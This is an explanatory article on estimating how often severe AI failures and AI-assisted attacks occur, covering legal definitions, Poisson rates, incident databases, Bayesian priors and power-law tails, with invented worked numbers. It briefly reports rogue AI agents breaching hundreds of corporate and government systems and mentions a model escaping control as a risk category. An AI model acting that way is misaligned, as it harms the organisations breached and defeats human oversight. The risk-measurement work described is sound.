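# Forecasting how often rare, severe AI failures and misuse events will occur

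## The event to be forecast and what a rate says about it

Forecasts of severe AI failures and misuse estimate how often artificial intelligence will cause, or help to cause, harm above some fixed size, such as an AI-assisted attack that does a billion dollars of damage or a malfunction that kills dozens of people. Regulators, insurers and AI companies all make decisions that depend on that frequency, but hardly any such events have happened yet. When the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center studied how a large AI-enabled terrorist attack might come about, Casper called the work a "pre-mortem", an analysis of a disaster before it happens, in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). With no events on record, or only one, a forecaster can't tell a once-a-century danger from one that occurs every few years.

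Four kinds of evidence can help, and each has a different weakness. Records of past incidents show what has happened, but Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's finding that data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks. Experiments measure what a model can do in a laboratory, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and does not itself measure harm or likelihood. Expert judgement can address questions that no dataset covers, but often nobody can check it. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling a 10 per cent chance of doom "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible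 estimate. Causal models calculate how often harm will occur from the steps that must come before it. Engineers developed them for reactors and aircraft, whose ways of failing they could list in advance, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this condition does not hold for general-purpose AI.

### Who asks for such estimates

The most explicit demand for risk estimates comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign its safety chapter gain a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, and they commit to analysing every systemic risk they identify in their most advanced models. This analysis includes "estimating the systemic risk", which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains as assessing the probability and severity of each risk. Such an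 assessment is less specific than a yearly rate. The compliance firm Validaitor mentions two formats for the estimate, probability distributions and risk matrices, which are grids that cross bands of likelihood with bands of severity. A cell marked "unlikely, high impact" might therefore be enough.

The code does refer to time ranges and probability distributions elsewhere, but for the date by which a company expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. Signatories have discussed merging those dates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A forecast of when a dangerous capability will exist helps estimate a rate of harm, but it doesn't cover whether anyone will use the capability or how often they will succeed.

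California enacted its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks, publish summaries of the assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not require developers to state a probability or a rate. The think tank Brookings estimates that it covers roughly five to eight companies. Jackson and colleagues observe that both the European and the Californian rules leave the assessment method largely open, and that researchers have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

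The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of a 2024 essay, warns policymakers that published probabilities of AI-caused extinction do not come from any validated model or method. The objection is serious, but it applies only to existential risk, and the essay endorses quantitative forecasting in general. A billion-dollar attack is easier to forecast than extinction because losses of roughly that size do occur and people can count them. Harford makes a similar case for forecasting smaller disasters alongside the largest ones.

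### What counts as a severe event

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert forecasters were too vague to be held to account, and said forecasts need an objective measure and a deadline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a longer list of what to specify with a probability of catastrophe: the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. A severe event here is an AI-related event whose harm passes a threshold fixed in advance. Most of the difficulty in specifying one is deciding how much harm is enough, whether AI must cause the harm or need only assist it, whether to count all such events or only those that AI adds, and when several linked incidents count as one event.

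Four definitions in current use differ on nearly all of this. The first is SB 53's. The second comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public whose answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The third comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the same institute's dashboard of forecasts by leading language models, introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The fourth comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts, here called the MIT panel.

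| Definition | People | Money | AI's part | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property | a frontier model materially contributes | a single incident |
| LEAP | at least 50 dead | $100 billion | an AI-driven event | an event before the end of 2050 |
| AIRO, top tier | at least 10% of humanity dead | no money limit | AI is the proximate cause | a global catastrophe |
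| AIRO, a smaller tier | 100,000 dead | $220 billion | AI-related incidents | harm added up across incidents |
| MIT panel | more than 1 million dead | more than $100 billion | one of 24 kinds of AI risk | an outcome within five years |

The death limit and the money limit in each row describe disasters of different sizes. Dividing the money limit by the death limit gives $20 million per casualty for SB 53, about $2.2 million for AIRO's smaller tier, $100,000 for the MIT panel and $2 billion for LEAP. An accident that kills 50 people is far smaller than one that costs $100 billion, so a LEAP forecaster is in effect forecasting deaths. On the MIT panel's scale, the money limit will usually be easier to reach. An attack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would pass California's money limit and, on its own, no other limit in the table. Forecasts made under these definitions need to be adjusted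 for these differences before they are averaged or used to check one another.

Small differences in wording also change the frequency. Brookings summarises the Californian threshold as more than fifty deaths, which leaves out serious injuries and so describes a rarer event. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, fixes its $1 billion limit in 2021 dollars; otherwise, inflation would make the limit slightly easier to pass each year. A rate of events also leaves out harms that have no date, however bad they are. The MIT panel's top category, for example, includes the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy, which could happen gradually over a decade.

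The Metaculus question defines AI's role most narrowly, since it counts only AI malfunctions. It excludes an attack by a terrorist who got good advice from a chatbot that was working properly. Casper's team, by contrast, defines only terrorism incidents. The Californian definition requires only that a model contribute materially, but the contribution must take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from control. This appears to exclude a criminal gang that uses AI to break into a bank but directs the work itself, however much damage it does.

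The choice that forecasters most often leave unstated is whether to count total or added risk. In an invented example, thieves carried out ten very large bank frauds a year before capable AI existed and now carry out twelve, nine of them with AI. The total rate of AI-assisted fraud is nine a year, but the rate added by AI is two, because seven of the nine would have happened anyway with older tools. An insurer who must pay for frauds committed with AI needs the total rate, while a legislator asking what better-protected models could prevent should start from the added rate. SB 53 leans towards added risk, as it excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. LEAP asks the same question for a world of slow AI progress and a world of rapid progress. The difference between the answers is the risk added by faster progress, which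 is not the same as the risk added by AI.

A forecast also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for counting linked incidents. The Harvard Gazette reports that rogue AI agents from four developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026, which could count as hundreds of incidents, four, or one. California's legislators changed their rule while drafting SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that set the toll at more than 100 people and let the harm arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law covers only harm from a single incident, which makes qualifying events rarer, but it also lowers the toll to 50, which has the opposite effect.

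AIRO's smaller tiers avoid the problem by adding up all the harm from AI-related incidents, but a running total does not count events, so it cannot give a rate of severe ones. The two measures can differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that victims of cyber-enabled crime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, cumulative losses grow by $1 billion about every two and a half weeks, while a single crime that causes $1 billion in losses is rare.

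### From a rate to a probability

Once the event is defined, its rate is the expected number of such events per year, written as λ (lambda). "Expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions of the year, so a rate of 0.07 corresponds to an average of one event in about 14 years but doesn't indicate which year. Every rate depends on an exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could occur. If attackers make 200 serious attempts a year and each has a 0.035% chance of causing a severe event (invented numbers again), λ is 200 × 0.00035 = 0.07. If the number of attempts doubles and the chance per attempt stays the same, λ doubles too. This matters a good deal for a technology whose use is growing, because a yearly rate taken from the past reflects past exposure.

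Most people want a probability instead: how likely is at least one event by some date? The usual bridge is the Poisson model, which treats events as independent of one another and the rate as constant. Cut a year into *n* short slices, each with a chance λ/*n* of an event. The chance that every slice stays empty is (1 − λ/*n*)ⁿ, and as the slices get shorter this approaches exp(−λ). Over *t* years the chance of no event is exp(−λ*t*), which gives

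P(at least one event in *t* years) = 1 − exp(−λ*t*).

With λ = 0.07, the chance of at least one event is 6.8% in one year, about 30% in five years and about 50% in ten. The same model gives the chance of exactly *k* events as (λ*t*)ᵏ exp(−λ*t*) / *k*!, so the chance of two or more in five years is about 5%. When λ*t* is small, the probability of at least one event nearly equals the expected number of events, and people use the two interchangeably with little error. The difference grows with λ*t*. When the expected number is two, for example, the chance of at least one event is 86%.

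Solving the formula for the rate gives λ = −ln(1 − P) / *t*, which puts forecasts with different deadlines on one scale. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven harm event between mid-2026 and the end of 2050, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.04 a year. Dividing 62% by the 24.5 years gives 0.025, which is more than a third too low.

For AI, the constant rate is the weaker of the two assumptions, because models improve, more people use them, and defenders respond. A forecaster who expects the rate to change can replace λ*t* with the sum of the yearly rates. If a hypothetical rate of 0.07 per year doubles every year, the five yearly rates add up to 2.17, and the chance of at least one event in five years is 89%, compared with 30% if the rate stays constant. Any five-year probability therefore depends on a forecast of the trend, even if the forecaster doesn't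 state it.

Events are not independent when they come in clusters. Several attackers can exploit the same newly found software flaw, and others may imitate a successful attack. Suppose that outbreaks arrive at 0.035 a year and bring two severe events each. The average is still 0.07 events a year, but the chance of at least one event in five years falls to 16%, because the same harm comes in fewer, worse episodes. An insurer with a fixed reserve would much prefer unclustered events. Events can also make later ones less likely. Some LEAP forecasters expected a warning event to bring protective rules before anything far larger happened, and Casper hopes that the pre-mortem will help prevent a second or third attack after the first. In that case the rate changes after the first event, so the Poisson formula can still give the chance of a first event but is misleading about how many follow.

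### Chance and ignorance

A forecaster cannot know what will happen for two reasons. The first is chance variation, which research cannot remove. Even someone who knew that λ was exactly 0.07 could not say whether next year would bring an event. It most likely would not, and a year without one would not prove the rate wrong. The second is ignorance of the rate itself, since λ might instead be 0.01 or 0.3. This is an example of what the risk literature calls epistemic uncertainty, and better evidence can reduce it. Touzet and colleagues think epistemic uncertainty makes up most of the uncertainty about advanced AI. They attribute it to sparse historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and the way developers build them, by fitting enormous numbers of parameters to data without a blueprint of the result.

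A 90% range expresses a forecaster's ignorance about a quantity. It runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of what the forecaster believes, so the forecaster gives a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. For example, the prompt in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks for a best estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, and then for lower and upper bounds that the respondent is 90% confident the probability lies between.

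Suppose a forecaster's 90% range for λ runs from 0.01 to 0.3, which are also invented numbers. The chance of at least one event then ranges from 1% to 26% over one year and from 5% to 78% over five. These ranges are for the rate and the probability, not for the number of events, which next year will almost certainly be zero or one for any λ in that range.

The spread also affects the five-year probability. Take a forecaster who thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.13. The average rate is still 0.07, but the five-year probability is the average of 5% and 48%, or about 26%. Putting the average rate into the formula would give 30%, so the forecaster has to convert each rate to a probability before averaging. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the distribution around a central estimate of AI catastrophe matters at least as much as the estimate. That seems right for decisions. A regulator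 given only the estimate of 0.07 might reasonably wait for more evidence, but one who also knew the rate could be 0.3 would have to consider the harm that could occur during the wait.

### The worked case

The calculations from here on use one invented example, the worked case, which concerns AI-assisted attacks that each cause at least $1 billion in damage, at 2026 prices, anywhere in the world. Damage includes destroyed property, stolen money, repair costs and lost business. People must carry out the attack deliberately, with an AI system helping at a step that mattered, so accidents and malfunctions do not count. The rate is a total, so it includes attacks that the attackers might have managed without AI. All attacks by one group in one campaign count as one event. The rate of 0.07 a year used above is a first figure for this case and, like all the case's numbers, is invented.

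If a gang used AI to write its intrusion software and robbed forty companies of $30 million each in one campaign, the damage would be $1.2 billion, and the campaign would count as one severe event in the worked case. It would probably not qualify under SB 53, because people directed it and no single theft comes near the limit. The thresholds used by LEAP and the MIT panel are more than eighty times higher than the campaign's damage, while AIRO would add it to a running total.

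## Estimating the rate from recorded incidents

The most direct way to estimate a rate is to count past events and divide by the exposure. Three public records can be used for the count. Volunteers send news articles, court filings and academic papers to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and human editors select the ones that describe a distinct harm or near-harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger, automated record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, in which AI led to harm, hazards, in which it plausibly could, and unrelated news. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label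 the AIID's entries by type of risk, cause and severity, and collects no cases of its own.

By mid-November 2026 the AIID's numbering had reached 1,828, and the pace is rising. *AI Incident Roundup*, a three-monthly review by an editor of the database, covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The OECD's *AIM* listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, some 1,500 more than at the end of September. Many of these are hazards rather than actual events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that hazards made up more than a third of AIM's total earlier in the year. A careless search for billion-dollar events would include one hazard from 1 December, a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could wipe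 up to $500 trillion off asset values.

None of the three records yields a dependable count of severe events. AIM's severity labels come from a language model that reads three leading articles when the entry is created, usually long before anyone knows how much damage a large attack did. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, looked at the severity ratings of 75 driverless-car incidents in the AIID and found 33 negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, despite well-known deaths in 2016 and 2018. They suspect the rating reflects regulatory or societal impact rather than physical harm.

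### What distorts the counts

The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI causes harm more often per use, because people use it more, or because journalists report more of the harm. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incident reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD reports that, over a longer period, incidents have shrunk as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures how often AI causes harm per use.

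Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the database's editors must pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. Losses compound, so if each of the six stages let through 70% of cases (an invented figure), only 12% would reach the database. The cases that get through are disproportionately sudden, dramatic, English-language ones with a victim who speaks up. Editors' interests also affect which cases are included. The AIID's batch for mid-2026 contains a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

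Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average gap of 170 days between an incident and its reports. The delay curve they fitted has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. In November 2026, the AIID added a Taiwanese romance scam that had begun in 2022. Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that the totals for past years keep changing for this reason.

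Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. AIM collects articles about an event for four days, so it is likely to record later coverage as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

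A forecast of billion-dollar attacks depends most on knowing the damage and AI's part in it, and the records are weakest on both. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, an estimate made by running a language model on the AIID ranged from 23 to 970,166 victims. Totals also vary widely with how losses are attributed to AI. In the FBI's figures for the same year, investment-fraud complaints that mention AI total $632 million in losses, while the cryptocurrency frauds that the FBI associates with AI-generated media total $7.28 billion. In AIM, the OECD labels a story about mass layoffs an AI incident while noting that the story is anonymous and unverified.

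Some of these problems are smaller for severe events. A billion-dollar attack is hard to overlook, and editors would probably merge duplicate reports of it. Attribution is still a problem, because investigators may never learn which tools the attackers used. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments sometimes suppress reports of terrorism-related incidents for security reasons.

### Two attempts to correct the record

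Abraham and colleagues borrow methods from epidemiology, where officials have long had to act on late and incomplete case counts. They first scale up recent months' counts to allow for reports still to come. If 60% of a month's incidents have normally been reported by now, three recorded incidents become five. They then add exposure as an "offset", a term that makes a regression predict incidents per mile instead of the number of incidents. For deepfakes, they also adjust for media attention, using Google search data. Finally, they fit state-space models, which treat the level of danger as a hidden state that changes from month to month and generates the counts with some noise. The models use the counts to estimate the probability of each state, such as a calm baseline or a rapid expansion.

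The researchers could check the results against official records in California, where companies that test driverless cars must report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID's monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the official ones. When the researchers sorted the months of each series into phases, the two series agreed 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. The AIID had no driverless-car incidents in 54% of the months, while the official series had at least one collision in almost every month. In October 2023, the operator Cruise suspended its fleet after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The AIID counts rose with the news coverage, while Cruise's officially reported collisions fell almost to zero.

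Abraham and colleagues conclude that no model of this kind can determine risk from the AIID alone, and that experts who know the technology have to interpret the output. Their test may somewhat understate the AIID's value as a source for severe events, since newspapers have little reason to cover minor collisions. But the state-space model has a more basic problem with rare events. Even 75 incidents over 128 months were too sparse for the usual statistical tests of how many hidden states to include, and such a model can't be fitted to a record with no events. In the deepfake case, the difficulty is measuring exposure. The researchers used the number of stars that programmers had given to eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022 under every setting they tried, but stars are a poor substitute for a count of attempted frauds.

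Mengesha and colleagues ask only whether harm per unit of exposure rose or fell between two periods, reasoning that a steady bias cancels out when the same source covers both. An analyst estimates harm and exposure for each period and places the evidence in one of four tiers: direct measurement, a combination of partial sources, expert judgement, or abstention if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The analyst also gives each estimate *X* an uncertainty factor *u*, meaning that they are 95% confident the true value lies between *X*/*u* and *uX*. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times, turns these ranges into probabilities for each combination of trends.

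Their main example is Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, but a count of incidents alone would have shown only an increase. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gives a 59% probability that use grew while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both grew. The remaining 32% is "unclassifiable".

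The analyst sets the uncertainty factors by judgement, without an error model, and the method estimates only the direction in which the rate is changing, not its level. It works worst for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues declined to make estimates for AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and for deepfake investment scams because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported, a problem that also applies to the worked case.

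### What a record with no events implies

If the count is zero, dividing it by the exposure gives a rate of zero, which is plainly too confident after a few quiet years. The gamma-Poisson method starts instead from a spread of plausible rates and updates it with the record. The forecaster describes the initial belief about λ, called the prior, with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

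λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−*b*λ).

Here *a* acts like a number of events already seen and *b* like the number of years it took to see them. Under the Poisson model, the chance of *k* events in *T* years is proportional to λᵏ exp(−λ*T*). Bayes' rule says to multiply the two, and the exponents simply add:

λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−(*b* + *T*)λ).

This is another gamma distribution. The forecaster adds the number of new events, *k*, to *a* and the number of new years, *T*, to *b*, so the average rate becomes (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *T*).

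The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a general rule for priors, which in this case gives starting values of *a* = ½ and *b* = 0, equivalent to half an event observed in zero time. The rule is attractive because it gives the same answer whether the forecaster works with the rate, its logarithm or the average gap between events.

Suppose the invented record for the worked case shows no severe event in three years. The updated distribution has *a* = ½ and *b* = 3, so the mean rate is 0.5/3, or 0.17 a year. The percentiles are easy to calculate when *a* is ½, because λ then has the same distribution as *Z*²/(2*b*), where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of *Z*² are 0.0039, 0.455 and 3.84. Dividing these by 2*b*, which is 6, gives a median of 0.08 a year and a 90% range from 0.0007 to 0.64. The mean is more than double the median because a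 small chance of a high rate raises it.

The top of this range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom, far past the point at which Mengesha and colleagues would abstain. An insurer who has to quote a price may not be able to abstain. The distribution still gives a usable probability of at least one event next year, which is 1 − (3/4)^½, or 13%, when averaged over all the plausible rates.

Many fields use a simpler calculation, the "rule of three". If the true rate is λ incidents a year, the chance of three years without an incident is exp(−3λ), which drops to 5% when λ reaches about 1. After three such years, a forecaster can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 a year. In general, the bound is 3 divided by the exposure. The rule needs no prior, but it gives only an upper bound, which people sometimes misread as an estimate.

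The gap between a ceiling of 1 and a 95th percentile of 0.64 comes entirely from the prior. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible at the outset (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), the 95th percentile is also 1.0, and the median rises from 0.08 to 0.23. Because the choice of prior can triple the central estimate when a record contains no events, a forecaster should report the result under at least two priors.

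### Growing use shrinks a quiet record

These calculations give the three years equal weight, which is right only if exposure stayed constant. If use doubles every year, last year had half of next year's exposure, the year before it a quarter, and the year before that an eighth. Together the three years amount to 0.875 of next year's exposure. Replacing 3 with 0.875 raises the median for next year to 0.26 and the 95th percentile to 2.2.

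If use doubles every year, a longer record hardly helps. Past years then had ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on of next year's use. These fractions never add up to 1, so even an endless record without incidents counts for less than one year at next year's level of use. Doubling is a reasonable assumption, since the self-harm conversations that Mengesha and colleagues studied tripled in a year. If use triples every year, the limit is half a year.

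The same adjustment works for events that nobody recognises as involving AI. If investigators would identify AI's role in only half of severe events, recorded events arrive at half the true rate, so three years without a recorded event count as one and a half years of observation. The adjustment also handles reporting delays, by counting a month from which 60% of reports have arrived as 0.6 of a month. With rare events, adjusting the observation time is better than scaling up the count, because scaling up a count of zero leaves it at zero.

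| Worked case (invented): three years, no severe event | Effective exposure, in years at next year's level | Median rate | 90% range | Rule-of-three ceiling | Chance of an event next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use, every event recognised | 3 | 0.08 | 0.0007 to 0.64 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Constant use, half recognised | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.001 to 1.3 | 2.0 | 23% |
| Use doubles yearly, every event recognised | 0.875 | 0.26 | 0.002 to 2.2 | 3.4 | 32% |
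| Use doubles yearly, half recognised | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.004 to 4.4 | 6.8 | 45% |

All four rows describe the same quiet record, and how reassuring it is depends on how much activity it covers and whether anyone would have noticed an event. A forecaster who ignores both questions has in effect chosen the first row. California's driverless cars show that events can often go unrecorded, at least when they are minor. More than half the months with no incidents in the AIID fell in a period of regular collisions.

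The calculation also assumes that each use carries the same risk as before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, estimates that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. It argues that actuarial models built on past losses will always lag behind a technology improving this fast. If more capable models make each attempted attack more likely to succeed, even 0.875 of a year is too high. Better safeguards would have the opposite effect.

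### Driverless cars

Among AI applications, driverless cars come closest to having both a reliable count of incidents and a measure of use. US companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if automated driving was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose much faster, from about 57 million to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5. Their simulation gives a 91% probability that use grew while harm per mile fell.

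Even here, the exposure is partly guesswork. To estimate the 2025 mileage, Mengesha and colleagues took the roughly 170 million miles that Waymo, the largest operator, had driven in total by December 2025 and scaled them up using Waymo's share of the industry. One source puts that share at 49% of miles and another at 68% of crash reports, so they used the average. Using 49% instead gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, and using 68% gives about 7.5. The rate falls in both cases, by more than half with the 49% share and by a fifth with the 68% share.

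Using another record of incidents gives a very different rate. Abraham and colleagues divided the number of incidents in the AIID by the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024, and got 1.67 per million miles. News reports miss most small crashes, which lowers the figure, but the count includes some incidents outside California, which raises it. They also found a downward trend that was not statistically significant.

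Most of the crashes in the federal reports damaged property and hurt nobody, so the falling rate is weak evidence about serious crashes. Estimating the rate of serious driverless-car crashes poses the same problem as the worked case. If a fleet drove 187 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would put its fatal-crash rate below 1.6 per 100 million miles. Human-driven traffic in the United States has roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a year without a fatal crash at the industry's present size could not show with 95% confidence that the cars were safer than people. Showing that would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

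### Choosing a reference class

Jeffreys's half an event isn't based on any knowledge of the world, so a forecaster can often do better with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one being forecast to supply a starting rate. For example, if comparable billion-dollar attacks happened six times in 20 years (invented numbers), then *a* = 6 and *b* = 20, and the starting rate is 0.3 a year.

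A good reference class uses the same damage threshold and the same rule for linked incidents as the forecast. Its events should happen in a similar way to those being forecast, and its exposure should be known. These requirements conflict. AI-assisted attacks that cause at least $1 billion in damage match the worked case exactly, but none has been recorded. The class of all large cyberattacks contains more events, but most of the attackers had no AI, so the forecaster must estimate what share of future attacks will involve it. Smaller AI-assisted attacks are even more numerous, but using them requires a rule for extrapolating from smaller attacks to larger ones.

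If a forecaster uses a borrowed class without adjustment, its 20 years of attacks count as 20 years of evidence about AI. Three years without an incident then lower the mean only from 0.3 to 6/23, or 0.26. A forecaster who trusts the comparison less can divide *a* and *b* by the same factor. Dividing both by four keeps the starting rate at 0.3 but gives the new record more influence, so three years without an incident lower the mean to 1.5/8, or 0.19. The forecaster chooses the factor by judging how closely the old cases resemble the new ones, since no formula gives it.

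Plausible reference classes can show opposite trends. Mengesha and colleagues looked for a measure of cyberattacks on large financial firms in the yearly breach reports of the telecoms company Verizon. Breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 between one reporting year and the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The narrower class fits the question better, but Mengesha and colleagues attribute its fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data.

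Waiting for more evidence seldom settles such a disagreement. Suppose a second reference class for the same kind of attack has one event in 40 years, a rate of 0.025 per year, compared with 0.3 for the first class. Three years without an event have a 93% chance under the lower rate and a 41% chance under the higher, so they favour the lower rate by only 2.3 to 1. With constant exposure, it would take about 11 years without an event to reach 20 to 1. Averaging the two rates gives 0.16, which neither class supports, and reporting only that average hides the disagreement.

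When two reference classes give different rates, it helps to find out why. One may count a campaign as a single event while the other counts every victim, or one may cover a period with far fewer targets. Correcting for such differences sometimes removes most of the gap. If it doesn't, the forecaster can keep both classes as separate possibilities, each with a stated weight. It also helps to list the candidate classes before calculating their rates, since it is easy to find reasons to prefer the class that gives the rate one already expected.

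## Estimating rare severe events from frequent smaller ones

A forecaster may have records of dozens of attacks that each caused about $10 million in damage, but none that caused $1 billion. If the sizes of the smaller attacks follow a regular pattern, the forecaster can fit that pattern and extend it to larger attacks that have not yet occurred. Seismologists, hydrologists and insurers use related methods for large earthquakes and floods, which appear rarely in their records.

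The simplest pattern is a power law, also known as a Pareto distribution:

rate above *x* = rate above *x*₀ × (*x*₀/*x*)^α.

Here *x*₀ is a size with enough events to count, *x* is the size of interest, and the exponent α controls how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. With α = 1, attacks ten times as damaging are ten times as rare. With α = 0.7 they are about five times as rare, and with α = 1.3 about twenty times.

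Suppose the record for the worked case contains 40 AI-assisted attacks in three years that each did more than $10 million of damage, or 13.3 a year, and none that reached $1 billion. The severe threshold of $1 billion is 100 times $10 million, so α = 1 gives 13.3/100, or about 0.13 severe attacks a year.

| Worked case (invented): exponent α | Expected number of the 40 attacks above $100 million | Rate above $1 billion, per year | Chance of at least one in five years |
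|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.53 | 93% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.13 | 49% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 0.033 | 15% |

The exponent alone changes the rate sixteenfold, and a difference of a few attacks above $100 million accounts for most of the gap between one exponent and another. The usual estimate of α is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(size/*x*₀) over all of them, with a standard error of about α/√*n* for *n* events. If 40 attacks give an estimate of 1, the 90% range for α runs from about 0.74 to 1.26, and across that range the rate of severe events falls from 0.44 to 0.04. Chance variation in the count of 40 has a much smaller effect, changing the rate by about a quarter in either direction.

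Incident records that omit smaller attacks can make the forecast for severe ones too high. Suppose α is really 1, but the records include only half of the attacks between $10 million and $100 million and all of the larger ones. The forecaster then sees 22 attacks, four of them above $100 million, and infers an exponent of 0.74 from that ratio. The forecast for billion-dollar attacks rises from 0.13 to 0.24 a year.

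Adjusting for use that doubles every year, as before, raises the rate for α = 1 to 0.46. This estimate shares evidence with the one based on three years without a severe event, because none of the 40 sizes reached $1 billion. Pooling the two as if they were independent would count that evidence twice.

Data on real cyber losses point towards the lower exponents. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found exponents below 1 in most business sectors and types of risk. With an exponent below 1, the theoretical average loss is infinite. In practice, the observed average never settles because occasional record losses keep raising it. Few if any of those losses involved capable AI, so they provide a reference class for the worked case but don't measure it.

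### Choosing a tail and a threshold

A power law is only one possible tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, offers a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. For many kinds of data, once a threshold *u* is high enough, the share of the events above *u* that also exceed *x* is close to

(1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how far events typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ (xi) sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the far tail behaves like a power law with α = 1/ξ, and if σ also equals ξ*u*, the two curves are identical. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(*x* − *u*)/σ), an exponential tail, in which very large events are far rarer than under a power law. If ξ is negative, event sizes have a maximum. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses this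 distribution for the size of extreme cyber losses and a Poisson model for their frequency, and compares types of attack by how heavy their tails are.

In the worked case, ξ = 1 and σ = $10 million reproduce the rate of 0.13 a year. Doubling σ doubles the rate to 0.26. An exponential tail in which attacks exceed the threshold by $100 million on average gives 0.0007 a year, or one severe event in about 1,500 years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, which 40 data points can only partly determine.

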